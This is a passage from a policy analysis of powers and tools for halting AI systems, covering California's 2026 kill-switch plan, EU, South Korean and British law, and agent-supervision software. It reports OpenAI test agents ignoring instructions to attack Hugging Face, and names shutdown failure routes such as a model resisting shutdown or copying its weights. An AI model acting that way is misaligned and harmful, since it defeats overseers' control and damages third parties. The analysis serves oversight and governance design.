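Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. In his veto message, quoted in R Street Institute's *California’s AI Contradiction*, he objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, whatever their use. He also argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that regulation should be based on evidence about how AI was developing.

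These objections were more about which models the bill covered than about the off-switch, so Newsom could support a kill switch in 2026 without contradicting himself. But his new plan also focuses on large frontier developers, so his argument about smaller models applies to it too.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), concluded that the industry needed independent evaluation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The law that followed, SB 53, required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but it contained no shutdown requirement. A California State Assembly analysis records that the bill's sponsors also dropped a requirement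 for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. Illinois and New York have similar laws, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

SB 53 mostly requires reports of incidents in which someone has already suffered serious harm. It also requires a report before any such harm if a model deceives its developer to get round controls and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. That provision might have covered some of the OpenAI agents' conduct, but a company could easily dispute whether the risk had increased enough. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents.

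### What Newsom asked for, and what he got

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, did not require any company to build a kill switch. It gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise him on the feasibility and likely effectiveness of four changes to state law:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to conduct periodic audits
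- having such organisations check developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, which outside verifiers would keep testing
- adding loss-of-control incidents to the events that companies must report

The agency met the deadline. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom released it two days later. The agency wrote it with advice from the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory design for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official.

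Under the plan, each large developer would prepare a procedure for containing its own models. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would work with cloud providers on ways to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent evaluators would test these procedures. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that they would look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as a model resisting it or copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider taking over the controls. Triton gives designers of an AI off-switch good reason to take that last possibility seriously.

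The state could order a shutdown if the developer was not already containing the danger and there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The developer would have to obey at once, but could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and they would have to withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

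This design avoids several weaknesses of the federal AI Kill Switch Act. California could act before an incident, would need a stated level of evidence, and would have to end the halt when the emergency ended. But the plan only makes recommendations, so legislators still have to decide what counts as compelling evidence and who judges that the danger has passed. A developer might also dispute whether it must repair a model before restarting it once the immediate threat has ended.

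The reporting rules could matter more than the shutdown order. Companies would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, usually within 48 hours, or within 24 if a catastrophe was imminent. OpenAI would have had until 7 July, the day it restarted its cyber tests, to report its agents' takeover of the package service.

The state might still not have ordered a halt, because OpenAI had repaired the service by then and officials could reasonably have concluded that the company was already acting. A power to demand further corrections before the restart would have been more useful. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project lists such a power among the recommendations.

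Another recommendation would let the state restrict developers before any emergency. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if the risk became unacceptable. Wiblin, who supports the cap, warns that companies might relabel the research to avoid it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law, but did not mention the cap.

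### Limits on California's power

Al Bayan notes that the report acknowledges the difficulty of disabling models already running on independent servers. SB 1047 had the same gap.

Companies might also challenge an order in court. Wiblin expects claims about free speech, California's reach beyond its borders and due process. The state seems able to answer the due process claim if companies get a prompt hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately, partly because mine operators could get a quick review afterwards. The claim about borders may be harder to answer, because a developer that could not separate Californian users from others might have to switch off a model everywhere, as Anthropic did with Fable.

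The legislature was due to return on 7 December. Under the ordinary timetable, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect when the governor signed it but would need two-thirds of both houses. A bill in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, but some might demand a weaker bill in return for supporting an urgency measure.

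### Auditors without a power to halt

In September Newsom signed SB 813, under which California will certify independent verification organisations that review AI systems for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. These auditors check whether AI systems comply with state law, which could include matters that have little to do with catastrophic risks.

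Neither law puts an auditor inside every frontier developer, and in his order Newsom asked whether California should require that. Some companies have promised to admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Amodei committed Anthropic to this in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that nobody could enforce it in court.

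| Arrangement | Is an outside audit compulsory? | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes, every year | A lawsuit by the attorney general |
| SB 813 (signed in 2026) | No | Recommendations to the company |
| Evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | No | Whatever the company agrees to do |
| White House accord | No | No legal penalty |
| California's November 2026 plan | Yes, continuously | Corrective orders, court limits on further development and, in an emergency, a shutdown order |

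Under SB 1047, developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also choose them, and can end the arrangement if it dislikes the results. The November plan would have the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. It also suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays auditors. One of its proposals, a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors, assumes that the companies would pay.

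An auditor's access depends on the same arrangements. OpenAI, for example, set the limits of the outside investigation into its agents. Amodei and Altman have both called for evaluators with very broad access, but the companies can still decide what that means in each case. Under the November plan, licensed evaluators would be entitled to reach the people and see the information they needed. They would also give the state their unredacted findings, so a company could not remove an embarrassing passage before officials saw it.

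### Whether inspection is enough

Auditors do not need to switch off an AI system themselves if their findings push its owner to act. Publicity is the easiest form of pressure to apply. A developer could lose customers after a damaging report, particularly businesses that must explain their choice of supplier. But a model in internal testing has no customers, and OpenAI's agents mostly ran on such a model. Publicity also depends on how much the company allows the auditor to publish.

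Liability could add to the pressure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks. In such a case, an auditor's earlier warning would be damaging evidence against a company that ignored it. That also gives companies a reason to keep auditors away from awkward questions. Lawmakers can also weaken the pressure. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection against claims for injury or property damage. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also made an overly generous certificate very valuable.

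Insurers can impose consequences before an accident. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered and could refuse cover if an owner neglected repairs. Boilers were broadly similar and exploded often, so the company could also learn from past accidents. AI insurers have far less experience to base prices on, and the worst losses might exceed any policy they could offer. The largest developers can pay for smaller losses themselves, so insurance would probably influence them only if the law made them buy it.

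All three forms of pressure depend on auditors reporting what they find. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with those companies. This pressure can exist even when auditors are unpaid, as METR was for its work on the Hugging Face attack.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are hired, paid and checked can affect what they report. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely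 that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not show how much of the improvement came from assigning the auditors. Checking an AI developer's safeguards is also less straightforward than measuring smoke from a chimney, and two auditors may honestly reach different conclusions. Even so, the result strongly supports California's idea of having officials assign auditors.

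The Gujarat auditors could not close factories themselves, but they reported to a regulator that had that power. This is a better model for AI than an auditor who reports only to the company. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed something similar at the federal level. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by thezvi, quotes her suggestion of embedding accredited private organisations in AI companies to "call in federal and state enforcers when the companies fall short".

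OpenAI's own staff took hours to act on the alert of 19 July, and an evaluator who had to persuade officials in Sacramento would probably have taken longer. An attack in progress therefore calls for a rule like OpenAI's new one, under which staff pause the activity themselves. Evaluators could contribute more to decisions that take days, such as whether to restart OpenAI's tests on 7 July.

Wiblin wants the plan in force quickly but concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every laboratory in depth. Newsom's order gives California until May 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying verification organisations, and until December 2027 to complete its first steps towards the auditor registry.

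## Halting powers in the EU, South Korea and Britain

The European Union already has the kind of halting power that Congress and California are still debating. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can have a general-purpose AI model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, and national authorities can do the same to AI systems built for particular uses. The Act also requires some systems to have a stop button, but EU lawmakers have postponed that requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

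### Stop buttons in high-risk systems

The stop-button rule, Article 14(4)(e), applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. They include systems that help run critical infrastructure, select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or support police work. They also include safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. The company that puts a system on the market, called the provider, must enable the people overseeing the system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

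Perez objects that the Act does not specify what counts as a safe state, who may press the button, or who is accountable if nobody presses it in time. Engineers at a chemical plant define the safe state of each unit in advance. A safe state is harder to define for an AI agent halfway through a bank transfer or a software update, because stopping at once could leave the work in a worse condition than finishing or reversing it.

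Article 26(5) requires deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use high-risk systems, to suspend their use of a system if they have reason to consider that it may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to the instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. The threshold for suspension is much lower than those in the American bills, and deployers need nobody's permission to stop. But the duty covers only a deployer's own use, so a hospital that suspends a faulty diagnostic system does not stop it in other hospitals, which may not learn of the fault until the provider or the authority tells them.

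The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed both duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment or policing, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

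Neither duty would have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing their ability to hack software, which is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that the test met that exception once agents entered another company's servers, but OpenAI had meant to keep it in an isolated environment. A similar question arises under the AI Kill Switch Act, which excludes "structured testing".

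### Withdrawing an AI system from the market

The EU's other halting powers resemble those it uses against unsafe toys and machinery. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it and sets a deadline of no more than fifteen working days. If the company does not comply, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system in its own country.

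Under the Act, a withdrawal prevents a system from reaching new users, while a recall also takes it away from existing users or disables it. Only a recall would therefore halt software that customers already run on their own machines. If customers use a system over the internet, the provider can carry out either order by cutting off access.

Articles 80 to 82 deal with three complications:

- A provider may have wrongly classified its system as outside the high-risk category. The authority can check and require it to meet the high-risk rules (Article 80).
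- Another country or the Commission may object to a national restriction. The Commission then decides whether the restriction was justified, normally within six months of the first country's notice, and its decision applies across the EU (Article 81).
- A high-risk system may obey every rule and still be dangerous. The authority can require the company to remove the danger (Article 82).

The procedure in Article 81 suits products that cross borders slowly. France could ban a company from offering an AI agent there while the company continued to offer it in Germany, and the two countries could disagree for months about whether the agent was dangerous. If the agent were attacking other systems over the internet, the French ban would not necessarily protect anyone in France.

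The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. Authorities will therefore be able to act against systems that break the Act, but many of the rules a high-risk system could break will not apply until December 2027. Authorities can still enforce the Act's bans before then, such as the one on social scoring.

### Withdrawing a general-purpose model

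The Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, through its AI Office. Its strongest power is in Article 93, and the preceding articles let it gather evidence before using that power.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information from the developer |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, using outside experts if it wishes, and request access to it, including its source code |
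| 93 | Request that the developer comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the developer's information is not enough. Under the Act, a systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert.

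Before each of these requests, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If, in the dialogue before an Article 93 request, the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the US government before Fable's return had no comparable legal form.

The Act calls an Article 93 measure a request, but the threat of a fine makes it closer to an order. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Yet the text allows it to demand the more drastic step of withdrawing the model without first finishing an evaluation, as long as the measure is "necessary and appropriate". EU law's general principle of proportionality would still apply, and a court would probably expect good evidence before upholding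 the withdrawal of a major model.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gives to manufacturers. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer what remedies it has. It must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but this does not suspend the measure unless a judge agrees.

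These rights would have made a difference in the Fable case, in which Anthropic says officials gave it ninety minutes and did not elaborate on the threat. An EU restriction would also have been easier to apply selectively, because it would have covered a market rather than people of certain nationalities. Anthropic could have blocked European customers and kept serving others without checking everyone's citizenship, though some users would have got round the block by disguising their location.

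The Commission could not have used Article 93 in either of the summer's main cases, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models also began on 2 August 2026. Even today, it could do little about an unreleased model like the one most of OpenAI's agents ran on, since there would be nothing to withdraw from the market.

It is uncertain whether the Commission had made any Article 93 request by December 2026, when the power was only four months old. Customers would notice the withdrawal of a widely used model, but the Act does not require the Commission to announce that it has requested information or started a dialogue. Much of the article's effect may come from private negotiations in which both sides know that the Commission could go further.

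### South Korea's emergency shutdown

Since 2020, Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of a central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent urgent harm to human life or health. The request can go to a company that develops or uses the technology or provides a service based on it. The company must comply unless it has a justifiable reason not to.

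The company, rather than the government, carries out the shutdown, and as Perez points out, the mechanism works only when an agency requests it. The science ministry can, however, set minimum safety measures that cover how to stop a system from outside, so that a shutdown does not have to depend on the system's cooperation.

The law covers much more than AI models, because it defines intelligent information technology to include software that learns and makes judgments, data processing, connected devices and cloud computing. An agency could therefore ask a cloud company to stop a service as well as asking the developer to stop the model. This is useful for a networked system, since the agency can approach whichever company can act. But the article does not cover how to coordinate requests to several companies, or what happens if one of them stops a service the others depend on.

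Its trigger is narrow. A car-control system that endangered drivers would qualify, but the theft of data from Hugging Face probably would not, because nobody's life or health was in urgent danger. In an emergency, a company might also claim a "justifiable reason", such as that a shutdown would hurt other customers or that the agency had misunderstood the fault, and the article names nobody to settle the dispute quickly. It also doesn't set conditions for a restart.

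South Korea's newer AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation. Using that power requires showing that the company broke the law, whereas Article 60 requires only that there is a danger. An agency facing an immediate threat to life would probably still use the older law.

### The British proposal for a last-resort power

In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would update security rules for essential services and extend them to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* called this power a "kill switch", a term Sobel also used in Parliament. By 3 June 2026, eleven other MPs had signed the amendment,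 including two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

The amendment, known as new clause 12, would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State this power in an emergency. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

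- somebody or something had compromised a relevant network or information system
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to this
- the result posed a catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. So the minister could have acted before the catastrophe, but only after a system had been compromised. The clause also counted an AI system as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the providers of essential services, had access to it. Like the EU's market powers, it would probably not have covered a model that a developer was testing internally.

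The clause had better rules on preparation than most of the American bills. It would have required data centres to have shutdown equipment and secure communication channels with the minister, and to hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. However, the clause set no such conditions for restarting an AI system that the minister had shut down while leaving the data centre open.

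The Secretary of State would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown, with a debate in each House as soon as practicable. Sobel also told MPs that any operator under a shutdown direction would have an immediate right to apply to the High Court, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. The text printed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) instead attached that right to separate enforcement powers, under which officials could close premises or turn off systems if they believed an operator was breaking the preparation rules. An operator could still have asked a court to review the original direction under ordinary public law, but the clause did not provide for the special hearing Sobel described.

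MPs debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the Fable order. Sobel said he would not push it to a vote. MPs voted down three other amendments, and the bill then passed its third reading without a vote, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already contained a suitable power. The Secretary of State could issue a direction to a regulated organisation if a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, put national security at risk. Narayan gave the example of a direction to "cease using and isolate an AI model". He also agreed to meet Sobel and Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who had spoken for the clause.

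The government's power therefore applies mainly to a model's users. A minister could direct an electricity company to disconnect from a dangerous model, even one running in another country. But the model could continue to serve everyone else, and a criminal using it would be unlikely to obey a direction.

The government later proposed a broader version in the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes government amendments that would let ministers issue "vendor-related directions". These could prohibit an organisation from using a supplier's goods or services, or require it to disable them, if using them could create a national security risk. The organisation would have to belong to a category specified in regulations, but the supplier could be anywhere in the world. The amendments do not mention AI models, but a hosted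 model would seem to count as a service.

Ministers would have to consider such a direction necessary and proportionate, and would normally have to consult the user and the supplier first. They could skip the consultation, withhold their reasons and keep the direction secret if national security required it. Secrecy might prevent an attacker from learning about a weakness, but it would make a mistaken halt harder for outsiders to discover. Other hospitals or power companies using the same model might not know that the government considered it dangerous.

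EU powers might also apply in Northern Ireland. In the June debate, Narayan said the government was still considering how the AI Act would interact with Northern Ireland's special trading arrangements with the EU.

### Shutting down a data centre

Ward told MPs that Britain must be able to switch off dangerous AI systems and currently cannot. Sobel argued that only a minister responsible for national security and the public interest should make such a serious decision. He expected preparation to cost little because only a handful of data centres would need new equipment. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already gives ministers wide powers in extreme emergencies, but a specific law would let data centres install the equipment and practise before an emergency.

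The first of two practical objections is that computing work can move. Cloud companies run copies of important services at several sites, so that customers notice little if one site loses power. Their software would handle a minister's shutdown like any other power cut, and might automatically send an AI system's work to another site, perhaps in Ireland or the United States, where the British government could not order a shutdown.

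The second objection is that a data centre usually has many customers, most of whom would have nothing to do with the emergency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, told MPs that Amazon and Microsoft have an estimated 70 to 80 percent of Britain's public cloud market between them. An Amazon outage in October 2025 began in a single American region but disrupted British banks and the tax authority's website. Sobel cited a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a National Health Service supplier, that disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments. Shutting down the wrong data centre could cause the same kind of harm.

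Both objections are much stronger against closing a data centre than against stopping one AI system. An order to the developer could cover every copy the developer controlled, and other customers' services would keep running. The largest models also need many specialised chips, so they cannot move to just any spare server. Some data centres do little except AI work, so closing one would disrupt fewer unrelated services.

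In some emergencies, closing a data centre might still be the only option. A developer might refuse an order, or agents might have taken over the developer's controls. Officials might also know which machines an attack was coming from but not who owned the agents, as was partly true during the attack on Hugging Face. In such cases, cutting the data centre's outside connections could be enough, and would leave the machines and their records intact for investigators.

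The case for a last-resort power is therefore reasonable, but new clause 12 did not create one. Ward said the clause included proportionality, yet its text let the minister choose between stopping the AI system and closing the data centre without having to try a smaller measure first. A requirement to use the least disruptive measure, as in California's plan, would have answered much of the objection about unrelated services. Emergency exercises could also have shown in advance which hospitals, banks and other customers would lose service, and how quickly an AI system would reappear elsewhere.

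### The survey of forty governance instruments

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, including national laws, international agreements and private policies. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping AI systems. None fully specified how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when the system could run again.

The count is low partly because many AI rules have a different purpose. American state laws mostly require companies to assess risks, disclose information or report incidents. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called only for a voluntary testing framework. The Council of Europe's AI convention includes a right to contest decisions but creates no mechanism for stopping a system. Among private policies, Perez found no frontier developer's framework that committed the company to making its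 models interruptible or provided for halting one already running. OpenAI's rule on pausing tests after an alert, adopted after the July attack, suggests that companies' internal practice may be changing faster than their published frameworks.

The figure of seven out of forty is a better measure of AI law than of governments' power to stop AI. The Commerce Department took Fable offline with export controls, which a survey of AI instruments would not count. The figure also gives a voluntary company policy the same weight as an EU-wide statute, so it is a poor measure of how many AI systems are subject to a binding rule.

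The survey's findings about what these rules leave out are more useful. Perez criticises the EU's AI Act for failing to specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when operation may resume. This criticism is largely right about the stop button and the deployer's duty to suspend use. It is less fair to the powers of market surveillance authorities, since Article 79 names the authority and sets a deadline, and a company can end many restrictions by making its system comply with the Act. The criticism also applies when a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, because there is no breach to fix and the Act sets no test for when the system is safe to use again.

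Lack of coordination is a more serious gap for AI agents. In Europe, the Commission could act against the company that developed an agent's model, a national authority could act against the company selling the agent, and a business could suspend its own use. Each action might be right for one part of the system and still make the whole more dangerous, as when the firefighters shut down the locomotive above Lac-Mégantic. For example, one company might halt an agent that was supervising others and leave them running unsupervised.

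The gap on preserving evidence should be easier to close, because other countries could copy the AI Kill Switch Act's record-keeping rule without changing who may order a halt. Switching off a machine can erase its working memory, including traces of what an agent was doing. Without such a rule, a company could obey a shutdown order promptly and destroy the records that officials would need to decide whether the system was safe to restart.

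## Software layers that supervise networks of agents

Anyone who orders an AI agent suspended needs a technical way to do it, preferably without switching off a whole model or data centre. Many software engineers favour placing this control at the tool interface, where an agent's request becomes an email, a payment or a change to a file. A separate program there can block one action, or every action by one agent, without the agent's cooperation. Such programs already exist for use within a single company. Proposals for networks of agents with several owners are newer, and most are still designs.

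### How interception works

A language model only produces text, so other software has to turn its output into an action. Suppose a company's purchasing agent tries to pay a new supplier £8,000. A supervising program would handle the request in five steps:

1. The agent asks the payment tool to send the money.
2. The supervising program intercepts the request before it reaches the tool.
3. It checks which agent made the request, whether that agent may make payments, and how risky this payment is.
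4. It allows the payment, blocks it or passes it to a person. Here it might choose a person, because the supplier is new and the sum is above £5,000.
5. It records the request, the decision and the rule behind it.

Putting the spending limit in the agent's instructions would be simpler, but a model can ignore its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. For this reason, *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues for fixed rules outside the model that give the same answer every time. It cites Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and a Cisco security gateway as products that work this way.

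A company can add checks at other points too. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses a healthcare scenario to demonstrate a system with five checks. The system screens the user's request, adds guidance to the agent's instructions, controls how the agent uses each tool, asks a person to approve high-risk actions and filters the final answer. Unlike the approval step, the guidance depends on the model to follow it.

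Banks already apply transaction limits and fraud checks to every payment, so an agent tricked into a bad payment "still meets a control it cannot argue with", as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) puts it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, recommends also denying the agent access to the keys that authorise spending. If the supervising software holds the keys, an operator can halt the agent's spending by withdrawing one permission, without finding every computer the agent is running on.

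### Three harmless actions that add up to a breach

Checking each agent separately can miss a problem that develops across several of them. A hospital might use three agents, for example. The first is allowed to read patient records, and it writes a list for the staff of tomorrow's patients and the reason for each appointment. The second plans the day and copies the list into a shared schedule. The third books taxis and sends the schedule, including the reason for each appointment, to the hospital's usual taxi firm.

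Each agent has done something it is allowed to do. The hospital wants its staff to have the list, the planner to update the schedule, and the taxi firm to know whom to collect. But the taxi firm has now received the patients' diagnoses.

A check on the taxi agent alone would show an approved agent sending an ordinary schedule to an approved company. A network-wide check could label the information as medical when the first agent reads it and keep the label on every copy. When the taxi agent tried to send the schedule outside the hospital, the software would detect the label and either block the message or remove the diagnoses and let the pick-up times through. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a conceptual framework for this approach, in which the rules apply to an agent's whole sequence of actions.

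*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports the best available test of the idea. The researchers ran an online shop with five agents and fed 5,000 artificial sequences of events through it, in ten separate runs. Their network-wide system prevented 98.3 percent of rule violations, while checks at the boundary of each agent prevented 78.8 percent.

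That is a large improvement, but the researchers built the shop, the violations and the system that caught them. Five agents in one business are also much easier to follow than the 1,200 that found OpenAI's message board. If the hospital, the planner and the taxi service each belonged to a different company, somebody would have to see records from all three. The companies might reasonably refuse to share them, since the records would contain the information the check was meant to protect.

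### Agent IDs and shared infrastructure

A check that spans several companies needs a reliable way to tell agents apart. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every running instance of an AI system its own ID, much as every aircraft has a tail number. An instance is roughly one chat session, or one agent working for one user. The ID would contain or link to information such as who runs the instance, which safety certificates it holds, what incidents it has caused and which other instances it has started.

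Someone harmed by an agent could use its ID to find out whom to ask to shut it down. A website could block one faulty instance and keep serving the thousands of others that run on the same model. The keys and accounts that agents use today do this badly, because they usually identify a user or device within a single service. An investigator cannot use them to follow an agent from one service to the next.

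An ID is useful only if others can verify it, which requires digital signatures to confirm who issued it and a secure link between the ID and what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments, mainly with agents that make payments or contact people. They thought services should still admit agents without IDs, though perhaps at a slower rate. This is a sensible way to introduce the system, but while IDs are optional, they will mostly identify agents whose owners are willing to be found.

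This work has not yet produced a common standard. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) describes layered identifiers that would give a tamper-evident record of every action an agent takes. It is an individual draft, a type of document that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body, and it was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

IDs form part of a broader catalogue by Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare their proposals to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without retraining any driver. Besides IDs, three of their nine types of infrastructure bear directly on halting:

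- **Agent channels** would carry agents' traffic separately from people's. If harmful instructions were spreading from agent to agent, a service could close the channel and keep its human customers.
- **Oversight layers** would combine a monitor, which detects when an agent needs attention, with a way for someone to step in and reject an action or give the agent more information.
- **Rollbacks** would undo what an agent had done, for example by reversing a payment.

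Agent channels address a problem like the one Anthropic faced in June, when it could not separate foreign users of Fable from American ones and had to cut off everybody. A website that cannot tell agents from people would have the same difficulty in an emergency. Chan and colleagues warn that there may be limited time to persuade developers to adopt separate channels, because agents can increasingly use websites designed for people.

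Rollbacks would make a wrongful or badly timed halt less damaging, because staff could restore a half-finished job to its starting point. Rollbacks cannot undo physical harm or make someone forget a secret. Users may also watch their agents less carefully if somebody else will pay to reverse the mistakes. The paper suggests making users pay an insurance premium or part of the cost of reversal.

The 2025 paper is a research agenda and reports no tests of its own. Its proposals differ in how widely they must be adopted to be useful. One company can benefit from an oversight layer even if nobody else has one, while an ID is of little use until other services recognise it. Rival ID systems might not recognise each other's agents, and a dominant developer might prefer that. GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* expects companies to have the strongest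 reasons to build tools that help users control their agents and help agents deal with other services, because customers will pay for them. Infrastructure that protects against risks to the whole system is therefore the most likely gap for governments to fill.

A poor standard can be hard to replace once everyone depends on it. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan and mistakenly sent out routing information that took the site down worldwide. This happened because the system that directs internet traffic had no way to verify routing information. Chan and colleagues note that networks have been slow to adopt a version that does. A shared halting system for agents could spread a mistaken halt in the same way if it accepted unverified orders.

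### Governance-as-a-Service

In *Governance-as-a-Service*, Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary (2025) built an interception layer and tested it in simulations. A company would add the layer to its existing agents without changing the models or seeing inside them. People write the rules in a file, giving each rule a pattern to look for, a severity between 0 and 1, and one of three types. The layer blocks an action that breaks a coercive rule and issues a warning for one that breaks a normative rule. Mimetic rules describe good practice, such as supporting a claim with evidence, and breaking one mainly lowers the agent's trust score.

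The trust score lets the layer treat repeat offenders more strictly. The paper's appendix calculates it like this, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

trust = 1 − (αC + βN + γM + δS) / T

C, N and M are the numbers of coercive, normative and mimetic violations, T is the agent's total number of actions, and S is the total severity of its violations, with recent ones weighted more heavily. The Greek letters set how much each part counts. For trading, the paper recommends 0.9 for coercive violations, 0.4 for normative ones, 0.2 for mimetic ones and 0.6 for severity.

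The main text gives a different formula, which does not divide the severity term by the number of actions. If an agent makes 999 clean trades and then attempts one that breaks a coercive rule with the maximum severity, its trust under the appendix's formula falls from 1 to 0.9985, so the layer would treat it almost exactly as before. Under the main text's formula, its trust falls from 1.5 to about 0.9. The paper says the severity term is there to catch a single serious offence, and only the main text's formula does this well. The researchers probably used that formula for their essay test, because they report average scores between 1.3 and 2.3, and the appendix's formula cannot exceed 1.

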